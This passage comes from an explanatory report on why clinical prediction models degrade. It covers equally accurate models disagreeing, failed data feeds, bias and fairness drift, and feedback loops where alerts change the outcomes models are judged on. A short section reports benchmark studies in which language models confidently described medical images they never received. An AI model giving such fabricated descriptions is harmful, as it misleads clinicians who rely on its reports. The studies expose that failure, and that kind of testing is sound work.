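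The researchers found the same with hospital records. They trained 15 networks to predict acute kidney injury, using data from 703,782 patients in the US veterans' health system, and all 15 had similar scores on the standard test. When the researchers shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis, accuracy fell more in some networks than in others. In two networks that differed only in their random starting values, the changes reversed decisions at mostly different points in patients' records. In a preliminary experiment, a network trained without the time of day did just as well on the standard test, so good performance did not require that cue.

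Equally good models can give the same patient different diagnoses from the same data. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 50 versions of each of four network designs on each of five kinds of medical image. Only two of these 1,000 networks differed from the best in their group by a statistically significant margin. Yet the share of images whose diagnosis depended on the version used ranged from 1.2% for one design on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasound.

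Using a larger network, with 19.5 million adjustable parameters instead of 5.3 million, did not make this worse. On retinal scans and breast ultrasound, the larger network was 4.4 percentage points more accurate, and the share of images on which all 50 versions agreed rose by 9.9 and 12.8 points, respectively. On the other three kinds of image, accuracy and agreement changed little.

Training a logistic regression twice on the same data normally gives the same score, because there is a single best set of weights. Developers still have to choose logistic regression over other methods, and that choice can matter. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) found that a logistic regression and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, differed in 5.7% of patient subgroups. With five candidate models, at least one pair differed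 in 42.4% of subgroups, although not all five were equally accurate.

The reviewer sees the output of one model and cannot tell when an equally good model would have given a different answer. Hospitals could make this uncertainty visible by running several versions and sending an expert the cases on which the versions disagree, as Lockfisch and colleagues recommend. That would not catch every error, because all 50 versions misclassified some of the same images.

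### A broken feed among many inputs

A model with many inputs can still produce plausible predictions after one input fails. Suppose a patient has a predicted risk of 20%, or log-odds of −1.39, and the patient's results contribute 3 to the log-odds in equal shares. In a five-input score, each result contributes 0.6. If one is missing and the software counts it as normal, the log-odds fall to −1.99 and the predicted risk to 12%. With 66 inputs, the number in Epic's second sepsis model, each contributes about 0.045, and losing one lowers the predicted risk only to 19.3%.

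Nobody would notice a fall in predicted risk from 20% to 19.3%, but it would do little harm. The new test kit at Clalit mostly caused errors of this size. The danger is greater when several inputs share a source. If one laboratory connection supplies 20 of the 66 inputs and fails, the predicted risk in the example drops to about 9%. Real models weight some inputs more than others, so losing one important input could also have a large effect.

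Whether anyone notices a failed data feed depends partly on how the software handles missing entries. In *Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models for Cardiac Surgery Risk Prediction*, Dong, Sinha and colleagues (2024) followed the British heart surgery registry's advice and generally treated a missing entry as the absence of a risk factor. That may be reasonable for old records in which staff left out normal findings. In a live system, the same rule would make patients look healthier whenever a feed failed.

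A nurse filling in the bedside score would see that the lactate value was missing. A reviewer who receives only a number from a 66-input model would have to open the list of inputs, if the software shows one, and know which blanks were unusual. The decline Kopanitsa measured in four AI systems accompanied a rise in missing inputs. It was also gradual, so staff had no sudden change to notice.

The number of inputs may matter more than the type of model. The review *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset* concludes that using few inputs and recalibrating locally helps a model work in new hospitals more than a complex design does. One of its examples is a random forest with 20 inputs, which worked moderately well at five Chinese hospitals and better after refitting to local data. The review bases this conclusion on separate studies, which also differed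 in their patients and hospitals.

### Language models that change, or describe images they never received

The bedside score gives the same result for the same five values until someone changes the published weights. An LLM's answer to the same question can change if the supplier replaces or adjusts the model. It can also change when the model stays the same, because many LLMs generate text partly at random.

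The GPT-4 test in which 25.5% of radiology answers changed after several months does not separate these causes, and a changed answer is not necessarily worse. GPT-4 is also several generations old, so the figure is a poor guide to current models. But Guan and colleagues cite broader tests in which GPT-4 became worse at following instructions over time, and they warn that an update meant to improve one ability can damage another. An LLM that a hospital tested for drafting discharge letters could therefore become less accurate because of an update the supplier made for other customers.

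A reviewer normally sees only one answer to a question. The reviewer would have to ask again to discover that the answer was unstable, and the hospital would have to keep a fixed set of questions and repeat them to discover that the model's version had changed.

Fluent answers can also hide missing evidence. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) tested models on 175 multiple-choice questions that clinicians agreed could not be answered without the accompanying image. With the images removed, the models still scored well above the 20% expected from guessing, except for GPT-4o, which scored 3.4% because it often refused to answer. In a hospital, refusing would be more useful, since it would alert the reviewer that an image was missing.

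*MIRAGE* (2026) found the same weakness in newer frontier models, which confidently described details of images that did not exist. For every combination of model and benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the improvement from adding them. When the researchers told the models that the image was missing and asked them to guess, scores fell on most types of benchmark.

A small text-only model, trained on questions and answers with the images removed, beat all the frontier models and human radiologists on new questions from a chest X-ray benchmark. The wording of the questions evidently contained enough clues to the answers, so a high score on that benchmark does not show that a model can read an X-ray.

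These were benchmark tests, not hospital incidents, but they suggest that some models could return a normal-looking report even if a scan failed to load. A radiologist who opened the scan would discover the failure, but a ward doctor who read only the report would be unlikely to notice it.

### Errors in chains of models

Suppose a clinic uses one model to turn a recorded conversation into text, a second to write the note and a third to suggest a diagnosis from the note. Each step is right for 95% of patients, the steps fail independently, and any failure makes the final result wrong. The chain is then right for

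0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.857

or about 86% of patients. Of 1,000 patients, about 143 get a wrong result, nearly three times as many as the 50 that a reviewer might expect from any one model's test score. With five such steps the chain would be right for 77% of patients, and with ten, for 60%.

In about 93 of the 143 cases, the third model works correctly on a note that is already wrong. A reviewer who compares the suggested diagnosis with the note will find they match. To find the error, the reviewer has to go back to the recording or the patient.

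Assuming that the models fail independently gives a result close to the worst case. The chain would be right for 85% of patients if no two models ever failed on the same patient, and for 95% if all three failed on the same patients, perhaps because a recording was hard to hear. The calculation also assumes that no step corrects an earlier error. An LLM may correct an obvious transcription mistake from the context, but it may also replace a garbled drug name with a plausible wrong one.

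Adding components can also make a system safer if some of them check the others. MIRAGE reports a method for combining cardiac models that, on their own, sometimes described images that were missing. The combined system never did this in the tests, and its diagnoses remained just as accurate.

The bedside score also depends on earlier steps, since a laboratory machine measures the lactate and software copies the result into the record. A clinician can read the lactate value at each step and recognise an implausible one, but a pathologist cannot interpret the numbers that a pathology foundation model passes to a diagnostic tool.

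Several tools may also depend on the same foundation model, and SHORTKIT-ML warns that all of them can inherit that model's shortcuts. Two tools with different names could then make the same mistake on the same slide. Faults are even harder to trace when hospitals adapt their own copies of a model, as Al-Horani and Tadesse (2026) note in *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems*.

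### Whether simpler models hold up better

Complexity can also protect against errors, particularly when it comes with more varied training data. According to BIFOLD, the larger pathology models trained on more diverse data were among those least affected by hospital differences. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.69 between the amount of training data and robustness across the 20 models. One exception is Phikon-v2, which de Jong and colleagues found less robust than the original Phikon it was meant to improve on.

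*Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* compared older convolutional networks with foundation models on 14 types of soft tissue tumour. The foundation models did better on both familiar slides and slides from other institutions. Even the best of them lost 6–10% of their accuracy on slides that other institutions had stained, but adding a few such slides to the classifier's training data recovered much of the loss.

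Developers can also reduce the problem in an existing model. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) gave ten foundation models extra training to make them less sensitive to scanners and stains. The models' average score on a newer robustness index rose from 0.72 to 0.87, and their overall performance on other tasks also improved. Before the extra training, Phikon-v2 grouped images of lymph nodes by medical centre and not at all by whether they contained cancer. Afterwards, it grouped them by cancer and hardly at all by centre, even though the extra training used no images from those centres.

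Direct comparisons of simple and complex risk models over time have not shown that either type is clearly better. Dong and colleagues used records of 227,087 British heart operations to compare EuroSCORE II, an established 18-item score for the risk of death, with five newly trained models, ranging from a logistic regression to a neural network. Overall performance declined in all six between 2017 and 2019. Two methods based on many decision trees did best overall and EuroSCORE II did worst, though it was the only one the researchers had not trained on recent British data. Because all six models used the same inputs, the study cannot show whether a score with fewer inputs would have stayed accurate for longer.

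Calibration results are also mixed. The review *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models* cites a study of hospital readmission in which logistic regression kept a calibration slope of about 1, the ideal, on later patients, while tree-based models had slopes of 0.88 to 0.93. But it also cites a study of deaths among dialysis patients in which logistic regression had a slope as high as 1.567. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* reports that regression models, random forests and neural networks all increasingly overstated risk in the nine-year study of kidney-injury models.

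These studies compare accuracy but do not test whether clinicians notice a failing simple score sooner than a failing complex model. The history of the original EuroSCORE gives reason to doubt that they do. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes the score's record on 317,292 heart operations in Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011. Over that period, the average predicted risk of death rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, while the share of patients who died fell from 4.1% to 2.8%.

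A surgeon could read every item in the score and still not see this error in a single patient. More than nine in ten patients would survive whether the true risk was 7.6% or 2.8%, so almost every operation would seem consistent with the prediction. Only a count of deaths over many operations could reveal it.

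## Bias: unequal errors between patient groups, and how the gap can widen

EuroSCORE's error showed up only in a count over many operations. When an error mostly affects a smaller group of patients, it can go unnoticed even in that count, because the larger group dominates the total. To find algorithmic bias, a hospital has to count errors separately for each group, and the result depends on which errors it counts.

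### Unequal errors and real differences in disease

*The ethics of data mining in healthcare* describes the two most common tests of fairness in clinical prediction. Equal opportunity requires the same sensitivity in every group, so that the model misses the same share of sick patients in each. Equalised odds also requires the same specificity. Researchers can also compare calibration between groups. *Fairness metrics in clinical predictive AI* (2025) counted 62 measures of fairness in 41 studies. Only one of the 18 measures developed for health care assessed clinical usefulness.

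If sepsis is more common among older patients, an accurate model will flag more of them, so flagging one group more often than another is not bias in itself. A real difference in disease rates can also produce unequal error rates, even when every predicted risk is correct. Suppose a model correctly gives each patient a risk of either 10% or 40%, and the hospital sends an alert at 40%. Groups A and B have 1,000 patients each, but more patients in group A have a 40% risk.

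| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients at 40% risk (alert) | 500 | 100 |
| Patients at 10% risk (no alert) | 500 | 900 |
| Patients with the disease | 250 | 130 |
| Cases caught | 200 (80%) | 40 (31%) |
| False alarms among healthy patients | 300 of 750 (40%) | 60 of 870 (7%) |

In both groups, 40% of alerts are correct, but the model catches 80% of cases in group A and only 31% in group B. To catch 80% in group B too, the hospital would have to flag about 640 more patients there whose risk is only 10%, while not flagging group A patients with the same risk. When disease rates differ between groups, a hospital generally has to choose between treating patients with the same risk the same way and missing the same share of cases in each group.

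Unequal error rates can reflect both different disease rates and faults in the model. The Jordanian model in *Real-World Pharmacotherapy-Driven Cardiovascular Risk Prediction Using Interpretable Machine Learning* had a sensitivity of 90% in men and 76% in women, but a specificity of 49% in men and 80% in women. Its calibration was acceptable in both sexes. Different disease rates probably do not fully explain these gaps, because the model was also worse at ranking men by risk, with an AUROC of 0.757 compared with 0.854 for women.

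*Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* describes a model that predicts death within 30 days among intensive care patients. Its AUROC was 0.897 overall, 0.955 for patients under 50, and 0.853 for those aged 80 or over, who died most often. Among Black patients, predicted and observed risks differed by about 2.4 percentage points. Recalibrating the model for that group could correct this difference.

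### Where the gaps come from

Training usually picks the settings that give the smallest total error, so a group with few patients has little influence on the result. If a change to the model corrects 20 errors in a group of 900 and causes 10 in a group of 100, training will favour the change. *Advancing health equity in proactive health management* explains that this can cause a model to lose warning signs specific to a small group.

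Collecting more data does not always make errors more equal between patient groups. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, combined intensive care records from different hospitals or departments. The extra data sometimes improved performance for particular groups and sometimes made it worse, because the added records came from different patients and settings.

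A model trained on plenty of data can also be biased because its label measures the wrong thing. In a well-known case, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial score that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. The score, which did not use race as an input, predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more.

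Cost tracks illness on average, but the relationship differs between groups. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, which the researchers attribute to unequal access to care. Accurate predictions of cost therefore underestimated how ill Black patients were relative to white patients.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large academic hospital. Black and white patients with the same score later had roughly the same costs, so the score was well calibrated for cost. But at the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the next two to be swapped were equally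 ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The researchers also trained new models on the hospital's data, changing only the outcome the models predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a version that greatly reduced the bias by combining predictions of cost and health.

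Human review did little to correct the bias. Doctors received information about patients who scored above the 55th percentile and considered whether to enrol them. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and choosing those with the most predicted illness from the same score bands would have produced 26.9%. A doctor could not tell from a patient's full record that the same score meant more illness in one group than in another.

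Unequal access to care can also leave some patients with less complete records. At the same hospital, Black patients had more chronic illnesses than white patients but fewer outpatient visits (4.3 a year compared with 4.9). Doctors may therefore have had fewer chances to record their diagnoses or order routine tests. A model that treats missing entries as normal would then underestimate their risk.

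Even when the records are complete, hospitals may extract data from them differently. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) examined a model for predicting readmission that lost accuracy for some patients when researchers applied it to another hospital. The researchers traced part of the loss to one field about patients' encounters with the hospital, which the two hospitals had extracted differently. After they corrected the field, changes in the inputs no longer caused a significant fall in accuracy for any group.

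Leaving race and sex out of a model's inputs may not remove that information if the inputs include medical images. CheXzero is a model trained on chest X-rays paired with radiologists' reports. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a simple classifier could infer patients' traits from CheXzero's internal representation of 480 X-rays. The classifier identified women with an AUROC of 0.92 and Black patients with an AUROC of 0.78. Three radiologists who looked at the same X-rays did only slightly better than chance at identifying race.

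CheXzero detected several conditions as well as radiologists did in a set of 666 X-rays, but its rate of missed cases differed more between patient groups than theirs did. In a much larger set from Boston, it was more likely to label sick patients as healthy if they were women, Black or under 40. The model may use these traits as a shortcut, although being able to infer race does not prove that it does. Different disease rates, as in the two-group table, could also explain some of the age gap, because younger patients are usually healthier.

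Errors are worth comparing between patients with different diagnoses or at different hospitals, as well as by race, sex and age. Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk reviewed 73 studies of fairness in health care AI and found that 90% grouped patients by legally protected traits, 14% by clinical factors and 5% by features of the hospital or health system. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, a model for predicting death at seven hospitals in the Toronto area performed consistently for men and women, but its AUROC was 0.87 for patients with infectious diseases and 0.77 for those with tumours.

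### How an average hides a growing gap

A model can start with equal error rates and become biased later. Suppose 1,000 patients develop sepsis, 900 in group A and 100 in group B, and a model detects 80% of cases in each group. Later, the hospital checks another 1,000 cases with the same mix.

| | Group A | Group B | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected at first | 720 of 900 (80%) | 80 of 100 (80%) | 800 of 1,000 (80.0%) |
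| Detected later | 738 of 900 (82%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 798 of 1,000 (79.8%) |

The number of missed cases in group B has doubled from 20 to 40, but the overall figure has barely moved. It is a weighted average:

Overall sensitivity = 0.9 × (sensitivity in A) + 0.1 × (sensitivity in B)

The fall of 20 percentage points in group B lowers the average by 2 points, and the rise of 2 points in group A adds back 1.8. Chance alone typically moves the average by about a point from one set of 1,000 cases to the next, so the hospital would have no reason to investigate a fall of 0.2.

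Giving both groups equal weight would expose the problem, because the average would fall from 80% to 71%. Fazilati, Rajabi and colleagues (2026), in *TRIAGE*, illustrate the same effect with three types of abnormal heart rhythm. A model's sensitivity was 77% when they pooled all cases but 69% when they weighted each type equally, because the model did worse on the rarer types.

Drift can create such a gap when a change in care affects groups differently, for example if a clinic that mainly treats patients from group B starts entering blood pressure readings later. Dolin and colleagues warn that average measures can hide this kind of decline. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* uses the term "fairness drift" for changes in a model's performance that differ in size between groups.

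### Fairness drift in 11 years of surgical data

The most detailed evidence comes from 1,739,666 operations on US veterans between 2013 and 2023. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) trained three random forests on the 2013 data to predict death, pneumonia and unplanned readmission within 30 days of surgery. They then measured the models' performance every quarter from 2014 to 2023, comparing Black with white patients and women with men.

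The researchers left one copy of each model unchanged. Software monitored the calibration of a second copy across all patients and recalibrated that copy when its predictions became less accurate. It recalibrated the death model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times. Recalibration adjusted the predicted risks but did not retrain the models.

In the unchanged pneumonia model, specificity fell for both Black and white patients but fell further for Black patients, so the gap grew. Recalibration improved specificity for both groups but did not close the gap. The readmission model also became less accurate over time, but by similar amounts for Black and white patients, so the gaps between them stayed about the same.

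The gap in specificity between women and men grew in all three unchanged models. Specificity started 9 to 13 percentage points higher for women, so they had fewer false alarms. But the pneumonia and readmission models missed a larger share of cases among women. Recalibration returned the specificity gap to near its original size for readmission, slowed its growth for death and made no difference for pneumonia.

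A gap in calibration between groups can narrow because predictions get worse for one of them, as happened with the pneumonia model. When the model was left unchanged, its predicted risks became less accurate for men and stayed about as accurate for women. Recalibration helped men more than women, so it left a wider gap than in the unchanged model, although it did not make predictions worse for either group. The recalibrated model was therefore less fair by this measure, and a hospital that compared the two versions only by the size of the gap would have chosen the less accurate one.

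Davis and colleagues call their analysis exploratory. They tested many trends without correcting for the number of tests, although they used a stricter significance threshold than usual. Women accounted for only 9% of the operations, which makes the results for women less precise. The researchers built the models for the study, so the results show changes in predictions, not in the care patients received.

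### Retraining can narrow one gap and widen another

Full retraining also has mixed effects on fairness. *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates* (Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues, 2026) used glucose readings from 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes to predict weeks with repeated, prolonged high blood sugar. The study divided the patients into six successive batches and compared several ways of updating a logistic regression as each batch arrived. The table gives the average difference in sensitivity between two groups of patients, in percentage points.

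| Groups compared by | No retraining | Retrained on latest data only | Retrained on all past data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 21 | 13 | 16 |
| Age | 16 | 17 | 12 |
| Caregiver's education | 25 | 20 | 17 |
| Caregiver's income | 19 | 19 | 17 |

In these figures, retraining on only the latest data slightly widened the gap for age compared with no retraining, made no difference for income, and narrowed the gaps for education and sex. Compared with retraining on all past data, it left wider gaps for age, education and income, but a narrower one for sex. The figures do not support Bilionis and colleagues' statement that retraining on only the latest data consistently widened the gaps.

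Retraining on all past data narrowed all four gaps in sensitivity but widened a gap in AUROC, which measures how well the model ranks patients. The difference between children of more and less educated caregivers was 0.10, compared with 0.07 without retraining. The differences and the study were both small, and even the best versions of the model had an average AUROC of only about 0.65.

The researchers also tried withholding predictions for patients who were unlike those in the training data, leaving clinicians to decide without the model. Among patients from lower-income families, 8.4% had more than a tenth of their weekly predictions withheld, compared with 5.3% of those from higher-income families. A safeguard against unreliable predictions can therefore give some groups less of any benefit the model provides.

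### Bias in language models

A patient's race or sex may be a single word in the description given to an LLM. Researchers can test for bias by changing only that word and comparing the answers. Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues (2026) did this with 286 published cases in *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*. They wrote eight versions of each case, one for each combination of four racial or ethnic groups and two sexes.

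The researchers gave the cases to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with either the images or a written description of them. They used three prompts and repeated each test three times, producing 123,552 answers. GPT-5 did best, correctly diagnosing between 80.5% and 82.3% of cases from written descriptions, depending on the prompt and the patient's stated race and sex.

Horiuchi and colleagues conclude that the models showed racial and sex bias, but they found about as many significant differences as chance would produce. Ten of the 216 comparisons between racial or ethnic groups were significant at the 5% level, where about 11 would be expected if there were no real differences. Four of the 72 comparisons between sexes were significant, where between three and four would be expected. The researchers chose not to correct for the number of comparisons, to avoid missing possible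 differences.

None of the significant differences occurred when the prompt told the model to think step by step, and the researchers suggest that this instruction may reduce bias. But if those differences were due to chance, there was no bias to reduce.

These results do not show that clinical LLMs are free of bias. The test measured only whether a model named the right diagnosis, and bias could still affect its advice on pain relief or how urgently a patient needs care. The test also changed only one word in each case, so it could not detect bias that comes from less complete notes for some groups. CheXzero, which learned from text as well as images, had clear gaps between patient groups when tested on X-rays from real patients.

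### When people keep making a biased system's errors

Removing a biased model may not remove its errors if people have learned from it. In three experiments reported in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) asked participants to diagnose an invented disease by deciding whether dark or light cells were more common in an image. Some participants also saw advice that supposedly came from an AI system. The advice was correct for most images but always wrong for one type, in which 40% of the cells were one colour and 60% the other.

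In the first experiment, with 169 psychology students, those who saw the advice misclassified an average of 2.2 of the ten images of this type, compared with 0.7 for those who worked alone. The second experiment, with 199 people recruited online, added a later phase without advice. In the first phase, participants who saw the advice got 35% of these images wrong, compared with 6% for the others. After the advice was removed, their error rate fell to 18%, still above the other group's 5%.

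The third experiment, with 197 people, had a stronger result. Participants who started with the advice got 37% of these images wrong while they had it and 33% after it was removed. The others, who started without advice, got only 7% wrong at first, but their error rate rose to 37% once they received it, so practising without it had not protected them. About 81% of all participants said they had noticed mistakes in the advice.

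Participants also made these errors on images for which the system had never given advice. When the cells were split evenly between the two colours, participants who had previously seen the advice were more likely to classify the image in the direction of the system's bias. Vicente and Matute suggest that participants had learned a new rule from the system, or that they needed time to start examining the images closely again.

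Applying these findings to clinicians is an inference. The participants had learned the task only minutes earlier, while an experienced radiologist can draw on years of other cases. A trainee who learns to read scans alongside a biased model may be more like the participants. The system's bias also concerned a type of image, not a group of patients. However, a model that repeatedly misses a disease in one group would also give its users consistently wrong examples.

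## Feedback: when using the model changes the data it is judged on

Vicente and Matute's participants kept making a system's errors after its advice had stopped. A model's influence can also persist in patient records. An alert leads to treatment, the treatment changes what happens to the patient, and the hospital later uses that outcome to judge or retrain the model. In this feedback loop, the model's own use changes the data, whereas a new test kit or a wave of COVID-19 changes the data whether or not a hospital uses a model. Computer scientists call forecasts that affect outcomes in this way performative predictions, a term *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) traces through the research.

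### How a successful model comes to look wrong

Suppose a model correctly estimates that 1,000 patients each have a 40% risk of a serious complication, so 400 of them would have it without treatment. The hospital alerts staff to any risk of 30% or more. Staff treat all 1,000 patients, which halves the risk, and the hospital records 200 complications.

The model's alerts prevented 200 complications, so an analyst who later checks its calibration finds a predicted risk of 40% but an observed rate of 20%. The model then wrongly appears to overstate risk twofold.

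If the hospital retrains the model on these records, the new version will predict a 20% risk for such patients. That is below the alert threshold, so the alerts and the treatment they prompted stop, and complications rise back to 400. Retraining again on the records of these untreated patients would restore the 40% prediction and restart the cycle.

| Period | Predicted risk | Alert and treatment | Complications per 1,000 patients |
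|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model | None | No | 400 |
| Model in use | 40% | Yes | 200 |
| After retraining | 20% | No | 400 |
| After a second retraining | 40% | Yes | 200 |

The 20% is a correct estimate of the risk for patients who will receive the treatment, but the hospital is wrong to use it to decide who should be treated. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) calls the resulting error "performative bias".

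How far the cycle goes depends on the staff and the treatment. If staff treat a share *a* of the flagged patients, and treatment removes a share *e* of their risk, the observed rate is

0.4 × (1 − *a* × *e*)

This falls below 30% only when *a* × *e* is more than 0.25. If the treatment halves the risk, staff would have to treat more than half of the flagged patients before retraining stopped the alerts. If they treated fewer, the retrained model would still understate patients' risk without treatment, but the alerts would continue.

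The model's ranking also seems to get worse, even though it still ranks patients by their untreated risk exactly as well as before. Suppose there are another 1,000 patients with a 10% risk, who trigger no alert and get no extra treatment. Before the alerts, 400 of the 500 complications occurred in the higher-risk group, and the AUROC was 0.70. With the alerts, 200 of the 300 complications occur in that group, and the AUROC falls to 0.60.

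The first step of the loop, in which an alert changes a patient's care, probably happens in hospitals. The review *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* describes a study of TREWS, a sepsis alert system, that covered 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals. When staff confirmed the alert within three hours, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower, a relative reduction of 18.7%. The same relative reduction would lower the 40% risk in the example to about 32.5%, which would make the model look inaccurate without stopping the alerts. The study did not randomise how quickly staff responded, so other differences between the patients may explain part of the difference in mortality.

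Nurses passed about 55% of another sepsis model's alerts on to physicians, and the patients whose alerts they passed on were more likely to get antibiotics in time, according to *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*. But the nurses may have passed on the alerts for patients who already looked sicker.

### When a false alarm becomes the recorded outcome

The opposite feedback loop occurs when doctors withhold treatment because of a poor prognosis. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) give a hypothetical example in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*. A hospital offers ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, so the patient does not get ECMO and dies. After several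 such deaths, developers retrain the model, which then predicts a 0% chance.

This loop is harder to escape than the first. When treatment stops in the complication example, the complications return and can be counted. In the ECMO example, transplant patients no longer receive the treatment, so even if the technology has improved, the records cannot show that some would have survived with it.

*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) simulated a loop of this kind with records of 31,269 intensive care stays in Boston, about 10% of which ended in death. When a model wrongly predicted that a survivor would die and the simulated clinician trusted the prediction, the researchers changed the recorded outcome to death, as though the patient had received only palliative care. They then updated the model on the altered records and repeated the process.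 When a model wrongly predicted survival, the recorded outcome stayed the same, because the patient would have received treatment and died anyway.

After each update, the researchers reset the threshold so that the model would flag 20% of survivors. This could not keep the true rate at 20%, as a simplified example shows. Suppose 900 patients would survive with treatment, and the model wrongly flags 180 of them. If clinicians always trust the model, the hospital records all 180 as deaths. That leaves 720 recorded survivors, none of them flagged, so the threshold has to drop until the model flags 20% of these, or 144. The model now flags 324 of the 900 patients who would survive, or 36%. After another round it flags 49%, although the rate calculated from the records is still 20% after each reset.

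The simulation showed the same pattern. On test data unaltered by the feedback loop, the false alarm rate of a logistic regression rose over 50 updates while its AUROC stayed stable, because its ranking of patients hardly changed.

False alarms rose fastest when the researchers updated the model using only the latest batch of data, and slowest when they also included the original training data. Refitting the model each year on the previous year's records was among the worst methods, although earlier research on the same hospital had recommended it as the quickest way to adapt to a new record system. A regularly updated random forest did much better than one the researchers never updated when there was no feedback, but worse when there was.

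Adam and colleagues also varied how much the simulated clinicians trusted the model. False alarms generally rose more slowly when clinicians followed between 50% and 90% of its predictions instead of all of them. In another version, clinicians trusted the model less as its false alarm rate increased. This slowed the rise in false alarms for XGBoost, a tree-based method, but not for the random forest. The clinicians judged each model by its false alarms on the original training data, where the random forest seemed to be improving, so they trusted it more.

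Real clinicians would find it even harder than the simulated ones to know when to trust the model less, because the simulated clinicians could consult uncorrupted data. On a ward, if the model predicts that a patient will die and doctors then withdraw treatment, the patient's death makes the prediction look correct.

Adam and colleagues describe their study as a worst-case analysis. In the simplified calculation, recorded deaths would rise from 100 to 280 per 1,000 patients in the first round, which any intensive care unit would notice. Doctors also rarely withdraw treatment because of a score alone. The simulation is good evidence that a feedback loop can raise false alarms without lowering the AUROC, but it does not estimate how quickly this would happen in a hospital.

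### Three ways for models to disrupt each other

*Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (Vaid and colleagues, 2023) simulated the more common case, in which an alert leads to helpful treatment. The study used 130,000 critical care admissions at Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, and varied how often clinicians followed a model and how well the treatment worked. It compared models at thresholds that caught 90% of cases.

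In the first scenario, a hospital uses a model that predicts death and then retrains it once. The retrained model loses between 9% and 39% of its specificity. For example, if 900 of 1,000 patients survive and the model starts with a specificity of 70%, reviewers face 270 false alarms. Losing 9% of that specificity would raise the number to about 327, and losing 39% would raise it to about 516.

In the second scenario, the hospital used a model to predict acute kidney injury and later built a second model to predict death. The second model's specificity was 8% to 15% lower than it would have been without the first. Patients with early signs of kidney failure had received treatment because of the first model, and some survived who would otherwise have died. The records therefore made those signs look less dangerous than they are without treatment. The developers of the second model could make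 this mistake without knowing the first model existed.

In the third scenario, the hospital uses both models at once, and each reduces the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. When staff act on one prediction, the patient's condition changes, and the other prediction is out of date. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* explains that the second model would need fresh data, which can be costly or impractical to collect.

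The ranges are wide because the results depend heavily on clinicians' adherence and the treatment's effect, which hospitals rarely know in advance. The simulation covered only models that predict a yes-or-no outcome from tables of intensive care data. Vaid and colleagues found no updating method that worked in every case. According to I.M. Matters' *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), they recommend that developers simulate their updating strategy at each hospital before using it there, and that hospitals record how and when predictions influence decisions.

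### Why a rising AUROC can mean harm

In these simulations, feedback made models less accurate. A model can also harm patients while its accuracy appears to improve. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows when this happens in a deliberately simple setting.

Let *π*₀ be the hospital's earlier treatment policy. Let *π*<sub>f</sub> be the new policy, which treats a patient only if the model *f* predicts a probability above a threshold *λ*. The paper defines two properties:

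- The model and its threshold are self-fulfilling if the AUROC stays the same or rises under the new policy: AUROC(*π*<sub>f</sub>) ≥ AUROC(*π*₀).
- The model is harmful to a group of patients if their outcomes are worse under *π*<sub>f</sub> than they were under *π*₀.

The paper's main example is radiotherapy to relieve symptoms in patients with end-stage cancer. A medical centre has been treating everyone and wants to spare some patients the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and decides to treat only patients with a better prognosis, assuming the side effects are worth it for them.

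Patients with slow-growing tumours live longer, so they continue to get radiotherapy, although in the example it doesn't improve their survival. The centre now turns away patients with fast-growing tumours, who would benefit because their tumours respond better to radiation.

The effect on the AUROC is easiest to see with numbers. The ones below are illustrative, with 1,000 patients in each group.

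| | Alive at six months, everyone treated | Alive at six months, model's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumours | 600 | 600 |
| Fast-growing tumours | 400 | 200 |
| AUROC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

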